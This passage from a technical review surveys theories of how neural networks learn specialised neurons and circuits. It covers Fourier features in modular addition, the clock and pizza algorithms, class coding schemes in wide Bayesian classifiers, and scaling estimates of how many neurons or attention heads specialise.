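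Training on every pair leaves no new pairs on which accuracy could jump, so the theory describes how useful features appear but not how a network generalises from 30 percent of the table. The theory does help explain why fixed features fail. The kernel of a random network has an additional symmetry, since multiplying a and b by different numbers doesn't change it. It therefore treats all (P − 1)² waves with two nonzero frequencies alike, and regression with this kernel needs nearly the whole table.

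The extra weight penalty matters most for the circuit. Rubin and colleagues chose a penalty that acts on each frequency separately, and the rest of the action also separates by frequency, so a neuron's 200 possible frequencies are independent of one another in their solution. When all the probability has moved to the second minimum, every neuron contains nearly all 200 frequencies at similar strength. These neurons can still compute the sum because the unwanted terms cancel across them, but Nanda and colleagues found a different circuit, in which most neurons have one frequency each. In the theory, neurons have one frequency on average only in a very narrow range of noise just below the first transition. Rubin and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for a more natural penalty, which they could analyze only approximately.

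Equilibrium is also a strong assumption. With the published parameters, the barrier between the two minima is about 10,000 high at the point where they have equal action. Random noise would carry a weight over it with a probability of order exp(−10,000), so a network that starts near zero would not reach the predicted state in any practical time. The theory gives the most probable state at equilibrium, but predicting whether or when training reaches it would require an account of the dynamics.

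So Vaintrob and Greenspan are partly right. The theory derives random phases, output weights that match the input weights, and a sudden change from unspecialised to specialised weights. The Fourier modes follow from the symmetry of the task and are also eigenvectors of the random network's kernel. The theory does not derive single-frequency neurons. Nobody appears to have tested its predictions for modular addition in networks trained as it assumes.

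### Clock or pizza

Researchers have described two algorithms for modular addition, and Vaintrob and Greenspan remark in a footnote that the mean-field solution and Nanda and colleagues' solution differ in which one they use. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, introduced the distinction after comparing transformers with ordinary and with constant attention, for P = 59. Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying parts of the inputs. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points and works out which slice of the disc it lies in. Their scores are

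- clock: cos(ω(a + b − c)),
- pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The additional factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre of the circle. If a and b lie directly opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. We can therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the score of the correct answer depends on a − b. It did in the network with constant attention, where the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in scores and the clock formula explained 75 percent.

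By this test the mean-field circuit is a clock. In the solutions of Gromov and of Rubin and colleagues, the phases α and β are independent, and averaging over them leaves ½ cos(ω(a + b − c)), which does not depend on a − b. If instead every neuron had α = β, the average would be

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b − c)),

which is the pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. So the choice between the two depends on how the phases are distributed, and one mean-field description can cover both.

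The name "clock" fits the outputs better than the intermediate steps, because these neurons add two cosines and then square the result, rather than receiving the sum of the angles as input. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) classify networks by their preactivations. They prove that the preactivations for one frequency lie on the pizza disc if the phases are equal, and on a torus (the surface of a ring) if the phases are independent. In hundreds of trained networks, those that received the two inputs separately formed a torus, while those that added the inputs' representations formed a disc. Gromov's network receives its inputs separately.

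Transformers with ordinary attention, which Zhong and colleagues had classified as clocks, also formed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the original clock does not arise naturally. Both parts of the footnote are therefore doubtful, because the mean-field circuit has the scores of a clock and networks like Nanda and colleagues' have the preactivations of a pizza.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a common description of both. Each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly regular intervals. For P = 59 and frequency 15, the interval is about four. Together, several groups with different intervals leave only one answer, much as a number can be identified from its remainders after division by several different numbers in the Chinese remainder theorem.

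### Why each neuron settles on one frequency

Theories of gradient descent explain the feature that the equilibrium theory misses. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer that start with very small weights. At first all neurons are dormant, or too small to affect the output. A dormant neuron quickly turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the remaining error, but it grows slowly. When a neuron becomes large enough to affect the output, the loss drops, the active neurons adjust to one another, and the remaining dormant neurons turn towards the error that is left.

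For modular addition with a squared activation, they prove that the best direction consists of cosines with a single frequency, whose phases obey Gromov's rule. A neuron's correlation with the error is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three strengths, two for the inputs and one for the output. If a neuron of fixed size divides its weights equally between two equally useful frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two frequencies together give only 71 percent of the correlation that one would give. In the action of Rubin and colleagues, by contrast, adding a second frequency does not weaken the first.

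Kunin and colleagues also show that six neurons are enough to learn one frequency completely, so about 3P neurons can learn all the frequencies. This helps meet the requirement of few components, because the number of neurons needed does not grow with the width. Any further neurons are duplicates with other phases.

The theory predicts that the network learns frequencies in order of their strength in the input encoding. In a test with P = 20, 18 neurons and an encoding made of three waves of different strengths, the network learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last, close to the predicted times. The usual encoding has a separate input for each number, which makes all frequencies equally strong, so the frequency each neuron learns depends on its random starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes this as a lottery in which the frequencies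 within a neuron compete until one wins.

This account also has gaps. Kunin and colleagues assume that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once, although their method activates neurons one at a time. Their proof that the method matches gradient descent covers only a simpler type of linear network, as the starting weights approach zero. They also train their networks on all pairs, so their work doesn't address the delay in grokking either.

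*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis from modular addition to other group operations. In a network of 1,024 neurons trained on every pair of elements from a 15-element group, each neuron kept one frequency, the output phase matched the sum of the input phases, and the neurons were spread evenly over all the frequencies. Independent random starts would produce roughly this pattern. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, trained with weight decay on only 30 percent of the pairs, ended up using just five of the 56 frequencies. An even spread is the natural prediction because the frequencies are symmetric, so the theory still has to explain how training under those conditions selects so few.

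## Classifiers with the same kernel and different neurons

When a network sorts inputs into classes, one can describe a neuron's role by listing the classes that activate it. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, call this list the neuron's code and the collection of codes in a layer its coding scheme. They derived the coding schemes of wide networks from the training task. These schemes depend strongly on the activation function, even though the kernels look much the same.

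### What a kernel leaves out

In a task with two classes, suppose one layer of N neurons represents each class by activating only one neuron, a different one for each class, with strength s. In another layer of the same size, each class activates its own half of the neurons with strength 1. In both layers, the kernel entry for two inputs from different classes is 0. For two inputs from the same class, it is s²/N in the first layer and 1/2 in the second. As van Meegen and Sompolinsky point out, the kernels agree up to a scale factor. They are identical if s = √(N/2), which is about 16 for N = 500. A theory that uses only kernels therefore gives the same description of both layers.

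The example needs groups of equal size. If one class activated a quarter of the neurons and the other class three quarters, the kernel would show the difference. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that common kernel-based comparisons depend on how many copies of each feature a layer contains. But a kernel never determines the neurons completely. If two layers of equal width have the same kernel, one layer's activity is a rotation or reflection of the other's in the space with one axis per neuron. Some of these transformations only relabel the neurons, but most mix them together. Popular measures for comparing neural populations ignore all rotations, according to *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), so they miss what single neurons respond to.

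In a ReLU network, one can also replace a neuron with M copies and divide the incoming and outgoing weights of each copy by √M. Each copy then supplies 1/M of the original neuron's contribution to the output, the kernel and the sum of squared weights, so none of these totals changes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes in networks with one hidden layer. It shows that two networks can compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated kernels, and that networks with highly correlated kernels can compute different functions. Under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest possible sum of squares makes the kernel for a given function unique. The neurons are still not unique, because splitting a ReLU neuron into copies leaves that sum unchanged.

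Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, found the same problem in trained networks. They trained 20 convolutional networks on MNIST normally and 20 with an extra loss that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both groups reached about 98.5 percent accuracy, and CKA, a standard kernel-based similarity score, was 0.976 for both. Yet neurons in the second group responded more selectively, and neurons with the same preferred digit were more strongly connected to one another. Because the extra loss imposed this difference, the experiment shows that kernel comparisons can miss it, but not that ordinary training produces it.

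### The posterior of a wide classifier

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky give the network one output per class and divide each output by N, as in the mean-field regime. The hidden layers divide by √N. The weights have independent Gaussian priors, and the posterior is

P(weights) ∝ P₀(weights) · exp(−(N/2T) · Σ (y − f)²),

where P₀ is the prior, T is a noise level called the temperature, and the sum runs over training examples and classes. As T goes to zero, only networks that fit the training data exactly remain, and the prior alone decides among them.

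The width N, the input dimension d and the number of examples D grow together in fixed proportion. Output weights would then grow with D and cancel the effect of dividing by N. To prevent this, van Meegen and Sompolinsky shrink the prior variance of the output weights as D grows, to 1/D in a network with one hidden layer. This amounts to using stronger weight decay for larger datasets, which practitioners do not normally do. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky suspect this is why nobody had noticed these coding schemes before.

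The neurons of the last hidden layer affect one another only through t, the remaining error divided by T. Given t and the kernel of the layer below, the posterior becomes a product with one factor per neuron:

P(a, z) ∝ P₀(a) P₀(z) · exp(Σ t_r(x) aᵣ φ(z(x))).

Here a lists the neuron's output weights aᵣ, one for each class r, and z lists its preactivations on the training examples. As in the theory of modular addition, the neurons and the error determine each other. The exponential gives more weight to neurons that reduce the error, and t must make their combined output match the targets.

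Van Meegen and Sompolinsky solve for t and the kernels using a saddle-point approximation. The usual justification for this approximation requires a fixed number of unknowns, but here the number grows with D, and they call the step ad hoc. For linear networks, a separate derivation gives the same leading-order result. For the other networks, the supporting evidence is a comparison of the theory with weights sampled from the posterior.

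### Linear networks: graded responses

In a linear network, φ(z) = z, so applying the same rotation to the last hidden layer's activity and the output weights changes neither the output nor the prior. No particular set of neurons is therefore special, and one would not expect neurons to have sharply separated roles.

This matches the theory. With one hidden layer, mutually orthogonal inputs and labels of +1 and −1, a neuron's output weight a is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its preactivation on an example with label y is ay plus random variation of size 1, so a neuron with a = 2 separates the two classes strongly, while one with a = 0.1 hardly does. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this an analog code, in which all neurons respond to all classes with different strengths.

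The sampled networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and were trained on 200 orthogonal inputs with randomly assigned classes. The second layer clearly showed the graded code, but the first hardly did. In the theory, the learned part of the kernel in layer ℓ has strength of order 1/D^(1 − ℓ/L), which for these networks is about 0.07 in the first layer and 1 in the second.

A similar network with 100 neurons per layer learned to recognise the digits 0, 1 and 2 from 100 MNIST images. The code generalised to new images, and the error on 1,000 test images was lower than in the Gaussian-process limit, where the features are random. The average prediction of the sampled networks was identical in both cases, so feature learning reduced the error only by making the predictions vary less from network to network.

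### Sigmoidal networks: large groups with a shared code

The sigmoidal activation function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a prior variance of 1/D, the log-probability of a neuron's output weights is −D·E(a) plus a constant, where

E(a) = ½|a|² − (1/D) · log ⟨exp(Σ t_r(x) aᵣ φ(z(x)))⟩

and the angle brackets denote an average over the prior of z. The first term penalises large weights, and the second comes from the exponential above. For large D, almost all the probability is at the minima of E, so the distribution of output weights consists of separate spikes. At finite D the spikes widen into a mixture of Gaussians. All neurons at one spike share a code, although their activity still fluctuates around a common average.

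Several codes can coexist only if their minima have the same height to within about 1/D. The value of t adjusts until they do, much as feedback from the error balances two kinds of neuron in modular addition.

In the main test, a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons learned 500 orthogonal inputs. Half belonged to class A and a quarter each to B and C, and the target output was 1 for the correct class and 0.5 for the others. Three large groups of neurons responded to A and B, A and C, and B and C, respectively, and a small fourth group responded to all three classes. The theory predicted all four groups. It also has solutions with only three codes, but these are exponentially less likely, so the network does not use the fewest codes possible.

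The codes also depend on the target values and the temperature. With a target of 0.1 for the wrong classes, there were six codes, one for each single class and each pair. At 0.3, the codes for B alone and C alone disappeared, and at 0.4 so did the code for A alone. At 0.5, no code was visible at T = 0.08, but some neurons had one at T = 0.07.

The groups are large because the activation function is bounded. Suppose M neurons together must contribute 1 to an output. Each neuron's activity is at most 1, so its output weight must be at least N/M, and the squared output weights add up to at least N²/M. With N = 500, this minimum is 250,000 for a single neuron but only 1,000 for a group of 250.

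On three MNIST digits, with 100 neurons and 100 training images, each neuron coded for one or two digits. The code persisted on most test images, and the error was again below that of the Gaussian-process limit. With 100 greyscale training images from three classes of CIFAR-10, the code was just as clear on those images but disappeared on new ones, where the predictions were almost random. With all ten classes, 50,000 training images and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, accuracy on new images reached 45 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

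### ReLU networks: a few neurons apart from the rest

A ReLU neuron's activity has no upper limit, so a single neuron can replace many without changing the total of the squared weights. In a network of 500 ReLU neurons trained on 500 orthogonal inputs in three classes, three neurons became far more active than the others, each responding to one class. The remaining 497 responded in much the same way to every class.

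The theory for this case covers one hidden layer. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky start from the product over neurons and treat n of its factors separately. For these n outliers, they write the output weights as √N·ā and the preactivations as √N·z̄, where ā and z̄ do not grow with N. The contribution of an outlier to the output is then

(1/N) · √N ā · √N φ(z̄) = ā φ(z̄),

which stays the same size however wide the network becomes. An ordinary neuron contributes only about 1/N. The log-probability of an outlier's weights is N times a fixed function, so its values settle at a maximum and have no fluctuations in the limit. The other N − n neurons form the bulk. They all have the same output weights, so they share one code, and a single code cannot separate the classes. The outliers must therefore do so.

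Given t and the choice of outliers, the posterior is still a product over neurons, so the neurons are independent but no longer identically distributed. If the choice of outliers is not specified, the neurons are dependent, because if one neuron is the outlier for class A, no other neuron can be.

The theory can thus describe a layer with exactly one neuron for a given function, which no i.i.d. distribution can guarantee, but only because van Meegen and Sompolinsky assume the outliers instead of deriving them. Their equations determine the outliers' weights for a given n but not n itself, which comes from the sampled networks.

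With three MNIST digits, and again 100 neurons and 100 images, three outlier neurons each coded for one digit on both training and test images. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky ignored the other 97 neurons to make the calculation manageable, and the theory still predicted the network's outputs accurately. This is good evidence that the outliers largely determine those outputs.

Gradient descent without the added noise that produces samples from the posterior reached the same coding scheme on a sigmoidal network, apart from a few deviant neurons in some runs. On ReLU networks, it reached a less sparse code in every run, probably because it got stuck in local minima. The extreme sparsity of the ReLU code may therefore be rarer in ordinary training than the theory suggests.

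### One posterior, many branches

Relabelling the neurons changes neither the prior nor the error, so every relabelled version of a network has the same posterior probability. There are about 124 million ways to assign three outlier roles among 500 neurons. Averaging over all of them makes every neuron look alike, even though particular neurons have particular roles in any one network.

In the sigmoidal and ReLU networks with one hidden layer, neurons kept their roles throughout sampling. The posterior has a separate branch for each assignment of roles, and crossing between branches requires passing through very improbable weights. In the sigmoidal theory, a barrier of height 0.1 in E makes the intermediate weights less likely by a factor of exp(0.1·D), or about 10²² for 500 examples. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the neurons take on different roles even though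 the rules treat them all alike. The abstract of the 2025 version in *Nature Communications* describes the symmetry breaking as strong.

Linear networks have no such branches, and their output weights keep drifting during sampling. Sigmoidal networks with two hidden layers show both kinds of behaviour. Each neuron in the second layer keeps its code, while neurons in the first layer exchange codes over time. The first layer's overall coding scheme stays the same, and reordering its neurons recovers the original pattern. A statement such as "neuron 17 responds to class A" would therefore stay true in the second layer, but in the first layer only statements about the whole population would.

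The neurons of a trained network can have different roles even when the posterior is symmetric, which removes one objection to using mean-field methods in a theory of circuits. The theory has to describe a single branch, because averaging over branches erases the differences between the neurons' roles.

### Is a class code a circuit?

Class codes give neurons distinct roles, and in ReLU networks only a few neurons have such a role. But the roles come directly from the labels. In the orthogonal tasks, van Meegen and Sompolinsky assigned the classes at random, so the inputs in a class have nothing else in common, and a neuron that responds to class A has memorised which examples have that label. Similarly, on the small CIFAR-10 task, the code was clear on the training images but predictions on new images were almost random. The quotation-mark detector in Gao and colleagues' circuit instead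 responds to a property of the input that later steps use.

Even where the networks generalised, the codes contributed little to the computation. In all the examples, the error was lower mainly because predictions varied less between networks. The average prediction was hardly better than with random features.

Researchers often observe neural collapse in the last layer of trained classifiers. Inputs from one class come to produce nearly the same activity, and the class averages end up equally far apart. The average activity in the sigmoidal and ReLU theories also has this second property, which links the theories to ordinary training. Rotating the activity would hide the class code but leave neural collapse unchanged, so collapse is only weak evidence that single neurons code for classes.

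The earlier layers matter more for circuits, because a circuit needs intermediate steps. In the linear case, single first-layer neurons show little learned structure, although many neurons together carry a clear signal. With 200 examples and two equally common classes, the class shifts a first-layer neuron's preactivation by about 0.27, compared with random variation of size 1. In the sigmoidal and ReLU networks with two hidden layers, class codes appear in the first layer and become sharper in the second. But the first layer already represents the final answer, and the second mostly repeats it.

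This pattern is not universal. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained to imitate another network of the same shape, with about as many training examples as weights. As the amount of data grows, hidden neurons begin to match those of the target network, and this specialisation spreads from the early layers to the later ones. The early layers have a distinct part of the task to learn because the target computes its answer in steps.

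The theory of coding schemes also says little about the connections between hidden layers. Its posterior is a product over layers as well as neurons, and a layer depends on the one below only through the kernel. One can still work out the connections afterwards. Given the activity of both layers on the training set, the average weight from neuron j to neuron i is

(1/√N) · Σ φ(zⱼ(x)) K⁻¹(x, x′) zᵢ(x′),

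where K⁻¹ is the inverse of the lower layer's kernel matrix and the sum runs over pairs of training examples. Neurons with related codes therefore tend to have matching connections. In a redundant scheme, the part of a weight that reflects the classes is only of order 1/√N, so the connections are spread over the whole layer, as in Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory.

Sparse codes could behave differently. If the outliers in both layers of a ReLU network grow like √N, as they do in the theory for one hidden layer, the same formula gives weights of order √N between them. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled a two-layer network with 100 neurons per layer and three outliers in each, where such weights would be around ten times the typical size. These weights would form a recognisable set of connections between a few neurons, even if they carried only class labels. Their paper plots this network's activities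 and output weights but not its hidden weights, so the prediction remains untested.

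## Networks in which only a few neurons specialise

In the sparse codes of ReLU classifiers, only a few neurons specialise, but the theory of those codes takes their number from experiments. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) estimates such a number from the width N, the input dimension d and the task. It works out only how quantities scale, for instance whether the number of specialised neurons grows like N or like √N, instead of using exact equations. This makes the calculations short enough to do by hand, even for networks with two hidden layers and for attention heads.

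### How much data alignment requires

The argument is again Bayesian. Training multiplies the prior probability of each random network by exp(−E/2κ), where E is the network's total squared error on the D training examples and κ is a noise level. A network's alignment A is the overlap between its output f and the target y, averaged over inputs and scaled so that A = 1 when f = y. If y has a mean square of 1, the mean squared error is at least (1 − A)², so a low error requires A to be close to 1, although A = 1 does not guarantee a low error.

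Suppose that a tiny fraction p of random networks are aligned with the target. Training multiplies their probability by at most 1, so their total weight afterwards is at most p. The total weight of all networks is at least exp(−kD/2κ), where k is the average squared error of a random network on one example. The aligned networks therefore have a posterior probability of at most p·exp(kD/2κ), which can be close to 1 only if

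D ≥ (2κ/k) · log(1/p).

So the amount of data needed depends on how likely an untrained network is to do the task by chance. With κ = 1, k = 2 and p = exp(−1,000), the network needs at least 1,000 examples.

Most of the probability p comes from the most likely way for a random network to be aligned. Rubin and colleagues argue that trained networks have the same internal structure as random networks that happen to be aligned. If so, the calculation predicts both how much data a network needs and what its neurons do.

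### Three patterns for a neuron

Computing p exactly is rarely feasible, so they compare a short list of candidates. In each layer, a neuron's preactivation can follow one of three patterns:

- unchanged Gaussian, as in a random network,
- Gaussian with amplified variance, where the neuron still fluctuates around zero but more strongly along one feature of the input,
- specialised, where the preactivation stays close to a fixed multiple of one feature.

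Each candidate pattern has a penalty of roughly −2 times the logarithm of its probability. The penalty is the sum of two terms, one for making the hidden neurons follow the pattern and one for finding output weights that combine those neurons' outputs into the target. For a fixed hidden layer, the alignment A is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance V that measures how strongly the kernel represents the target. The probability of reaching A = 1 is about exp(−1/(2V)), so the second term is about 1/V. The predicted pattern is the one with the lowest total penalty.

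### The cost of a few specialised neurons

One example is a network with one hidden layer whose output is multiplied by 1/√N. The activation function is the error function, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Each input consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the target is a cubic polynomial of z, the component of the input along one hidden direction.

If the hidden neurons stay random, they incur no penalty. But there are about d³/6 independent cubic functions of the inputs, and a random network's kernel weights them equally, so V is of order 1/d³ and the total penalty is of order d³.

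A specialised neuron has a preactivation close to z. Its weight vector must have a component of about √d along the hidden direction, where a random neuron has about 1. This has a probability of about exp(−d/2), so M such neurons cost Md. They do not have to learn the cubic shape, because the activation function bends z into a curve that already overlaps with the cubic target. Each specialised neuron adds about 1/N to V, which makes V about M/N. The output weights therefore cost N/M, and the total is

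Md + N/M.

The first term grows with the number of specialised neurons, M, and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest at M = √(N/d), where the two terms are equal and the total is 2√(Nd).

In the amplified pattern, every neuron's variance along the hidden direction grows by a factor B. This adds a penalty of about NB for the whole layer and reduces the penalty on the output weights to (d/B)³. For a layer with 10,000 neurons and 100 inputs, and with constant factors dropped, the three patterns compare as follows.

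| Pattern | Cost | N = 10,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Gaussian | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Amplified variance | NB + (d/B)³ | about 55,000, with B ≈ 4 |
| M specialised neurons | Md + N/M | 2,000, with M = 10 |

So an estimated 10 neurons, or 0.1 percent of the layer, specialise. Each has an output weight of about √N/M = 10, ten times the typical size.

The unchanged kernel is favoured only when N exceeds about d⁵, or ten billion neurons in this example. Specialisation is therefore a finite-width effect under this scaling, but not a small correction to the random network. The probability of a specialised neuron is exponentially small in d, so a power series around the random network does not capture it, as in modular addition.

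### A minority that disappears from the limit

The specialised share of the layer is M/N = 1/√(Nd), which goes to zero as N grows, so the limiting distribution of neurons is just the Gaussian of a random network. A small sample of neurons from a real network would probably miss the specialised ones too, since ten neurons drawn from the 10,000 have only a 1 percent chance of including one.

Yet each specialised neuron supplies a tenth of the target function. So few neurons are enough because they make the kernel about a thousand times stronger in the direction of the cubic target. They change the kernel's overall size by only about M/N, or 0.001, but the random kernel's strength in that direction is only about 1/d³, or 0.000001.

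For a network with one hidden layer, Rubin and colleagues also carried out a fuller calculation. Let β be a neuron's overlap with the hidden direction, which is about 1/√d in a random network. Among networks aligned with the target, β has a probability proportional to exp(−(d/2)·S(β)), where

S(β) = β² − c · (β²/(3 + 2β²))³.

The constant c depends on the required alignment. When c is large enough, S also has a pair of minima away from zero, much like the action in the theory of modular addition, but here the outer minima can remain higher than the central one. If we ignore differences in the widths of the peaks, outer minima about 0.14 above the central one contain 0.1 percent of neurons when d = 100.

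In this calculation the neurons are still independent draws from one distribution, but the distribution changes with N, and its outer peaks shrink without losing their influence on the output. So the independence assumption can hold in a network with a few specialised neurons, but it is wrong to assume that neurons can be ignored because their share vanishes in the limit.

### Counting specialised neurons

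In the main test, Rubin and colleagues trained 300 networks with N = d = 40 on 1,600 examples of the cubic target. The distribution of preactivations matched the fuller calculation and had the shape expected from the specialised pattern. When they increased N and d together, the amount of data at which alignment exceeded 0.1 grew in proportion to d, as expected from √(Nd) scaling.

They then held d at 40 and increased N. They counted a neuron as specialised if its overlap with the hidden direction was more than three times the standard deviation of that overlap in a random network. The count grew in proportion to √(N/d). About 0.3 percent of purely Gaussian neurons pass this threshold by chance, but the number of these chance outliers would grow in proportion to N rather than √N, so the result supports the prediction.

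The same method reproduces the known result that the amount of data simple convolutional networks need grows as d^(3/4). Amplified variance and specialisation both give this exponent in this case, so the agreement does not show which of the two occurs.

### Two hidden layers

In a network with two hidden layers, of N₁ and N₂ neurons, the patterns in different layers can compete. Rubin and colleagues compare three combinations of patterns for the same cubic target.

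| First layer | Second layer | Cost to minimise | Order of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | d³ | d³ |
| Random | M₂ neurons follow z | M₂d + N₂/M₂ | √(N₂d) |
| M₁ neurons follow z | All neurons weakly follow the cubic | M₁d + N₁b/M₁ + N₂/b | (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) |

In the last row, each second-layer preactivation contains the cubic target with strength √(b/N₂). Rubin and colleagues call this pattern magnetisation because all the neurons align slightly with one function, as the atoms in a weak magnet align slightly with one direction.

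The magnetised pattern divides the computation into steps. A few neurons in the first layer find the hidden direction, and the second layer builds the cubic from them. With d = 100, N₂ = 10,000 and N₁ = 125, the last row has a minimum of 1,500, with five specialised neurons in the first layer, while the middle row has a minimum of 2,000. If N₁ rises to 1,000, the last row's minimum rises to 3,000 and the middle row's stays at 2,000. The first layer should then stay random, and ten neurons in the second layer should follow z instead.

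Widening one layer can move the specialised neurons into another. Rubin and colleagues saw this in 300 networks with d = N₂ = 10. As the first layer widened, its number of specialised neurons at first grew like N₁^(1/3), as predicted. Then second-layer neurons began to follow z, and the first layer approached its random distribution. These networks are tiny, but few other theories predict which layer will contain a particular computation.

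The magnetised pattern also requires matching connections, because the second layer has to take its input from the few specialised neurons below it. Rubin and colleagues show that the penalty for a pattern can be calculated either in terms of preactivations or as the additional squared weight the pattern requires. With squared weights, a candidate pattern can specify that one neuron takes input from another particular neuron. The method can therefore describe a circuit's wiring, although someone must first propose that wiring.

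### One large ReLU neuron or several small ones

The error function is bounded, so a specialised neuron gains little from larger incoming weights. A ReLU neuron has no such limit. Instead of M neurons that follow a feature with strength 1, the layer can have one neuron that follows it with strength μ, at a cost of

μ²d + N/μ².

The minimum is again 2√(Nd), now at μ = (N/d)^(1/4). With N = 10,000 and d = 100, μ is about 3.2.

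The two minima are equal because splitting a ReLU neuron into copies leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. The estimate therefore determines the total strength of the specialised neurons but not their number. Logarithmic terms left out of the estimate may favour fewer specialised neurons, because each additional one has to stay close to a particular direction.

Rubin and colleagues trained ReLU networks to compute the parity of two bits from inputs with a little noise. A small, fixed number of neurons specialised, and their strength grew with width as predicted. Several directions mattered, since the product of the bits x₁ and x₂ can be written as

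x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²],

and the networks developed specialised neurons along more than one of them. This result meets the requirement of few components better than the cubic example does, because a wider layer does not contain more specialised neurons. It also resembles the outlier neurons that van Meegen and Sompolinsky found in ReLU classifiers.

### Attention heads

Attention heads perform many of the steps in known circuits, so a theory of circuits should cover them. Rubin and colleagues consider a layer with H heads that reads C positions, each described by d numbers. Each head has a matrix that determines which positions it attends to and a list of weights that determines what it reads there. The target is the product of the first number at one position and the second and third numbers at another, summed over pairs of positions.

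If all the heads stay random, the penalty is of order Cd³. If instead the matrix entry linking the first number to the second grows to m times its typical size in one head, that growth adds a penalty of m². The head then attends to positions in the right way and needs only a large weight on the third number, which adds HCd³/m². The smallest possible total is of order √(HCd³). With two heads, 16 numbers per position and 100 positions, this total is about 1,800, compared with 410,000 for random heads. To reach it, the entry has to grow about 30-fold.

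This head, like the string-closing head in Gao and colleagues' circuit, has two parts that are useful only together. The estimate includes the penalty for both parts.

For a fixed number of heads, quadrupling the number of positions should only double the amount of data required. Rubin and colleagues tested this prediction with two heads, d = 8 and 16, up to 720 positions and between 350 and 1,000 training examples. When they plotted alignment against D/√(Cd³), the measurements fell on a single curve, which confirms the predicted scaling over a modest range.

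More exact theories of attention find that heads can specialise abruptly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives the posterior of a single head that learns to copy. If the attention uses the usual softmax function, which turns scores into shares that add up to one, the copying head appears in a sudden, first-order transition as the data grows. With linear attention, the change is continuous at first and then gradual.

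In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study several heads that must find one informative position among noisy ones. The informative position contains a mixture of hidden features. In the limit where D and d grow in proportion, the heads begin to follow the features at sharp thresholds in D/d. If the features differ in strength, the heads follow the strongest first. When the penalty on large weights is small, there is also a stage at which the heads have learned no features and differ only because they have fitted different random details of the training data. Different attention patterns alone therefore do not show that heads have useful roles.

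Catteau and colleagues also trained a small version of the language model BERT from scratch on datasets of different sizes and measured how often its best attention head linked a word to the word it depends on grammatically. This ability emerged sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes, along with abrupt changes in the model's error. The resemblance to their solvable model is qualitative, but it suggests that when such heads appear depends on the amount of data as well as the length of training.

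### More specialised neurons under mean-field scaling

These counts assume an output factor of 1/√N. In the mean-field regime the factor is 1/N, so the specialised neurons need much larger output weights to produce the same output. The cost becomes

Md + N²/M,

with a minimum of 2N√d at M = N/√d. For N = 10,000 and d = 100, this means 1,000 specialised neurons instead of 10. They make up 10 percent of the layer, and this share stays the same as N grows. The limiting distribution of neurons therefore includes them, as it includes the specialised neurons in the theory of modular addition.

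Göring, Nam and colleagues give another mean-field account of why networks need less data than kernels in *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data*. They attribute the advantage to weights on the relevant input coordinates becoming much larger than the others. The two accounts may be compatible. If a tenth of the neurons have a component of √d = 10 along the relevant direction, the mean squared component over the whole layer rises about elevenfold. Ten such neurons among 10,000 would raise it by only 10 percent. Measuring this average would therefore help distinguish the two regimes, but would not show whether a minority of neurons or the whole layer had changed.

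At the same noise level κ, the cost is 200,000 for the mean-field network and 2,000 for the network with the factor 1/√N. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the second network needs less data in this setting. Its cost also grows with N, so narrower networks of this kind would need less data still. This apparent benefit of finite size, which would count against the Discretization Hypothesis, depends on keeping κ fixed. If κ shrinks in proportion to 1/N under mean-field scaling, the bound falls to roughly √d examples, or about ten when d = 100. Ten examples cannot determine a direction in 100 dimensions, so the bound is then too low to show how much data the mean-field network needs.

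### Many neurons with different roles

The networks of Barbier and colleagues imitate a target network in which each hidden neuron computes something different, whereas all the specialised neurons in the cubic example do the same job. The width of the imitating networks is proportional to d, and the number of training examples to d².

With too few examples, no neuron matches any neuron in the target. The network with one hidden layer learns only the best quadratic approximation to the target function, and the rest acts like noise. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error does not depend on how the target's hidden weights are distributed. Above a threshold in D/d², individual neurons start to align with those in the target. Neurons with the largest output weights align first, because they affect the output most.

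In one test, the target's output weights had two possible sizes, one three times the other. The theory predicts two separate transitions, and sampled networks with d = 200 and 100 hidden neurons followed the predicted curves. The neurons with small output weights specialised only at about D = 5d², or 200,000 examples. If output weights vary continuously, such transitions occur in an unlimited sequence.

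Because the target here has many neurons, a finite fraction of the layer specialises, whereas in the cubic example that fraction vanishes. The number of specialised neurons therefore depends on how many different things the task requires as well as on width. Barbier and colleagues come closer to meeting the requirement that neurons have distinct roles, but those roles were already present as neurons in the target network, and natural data does not specify roles in advance.

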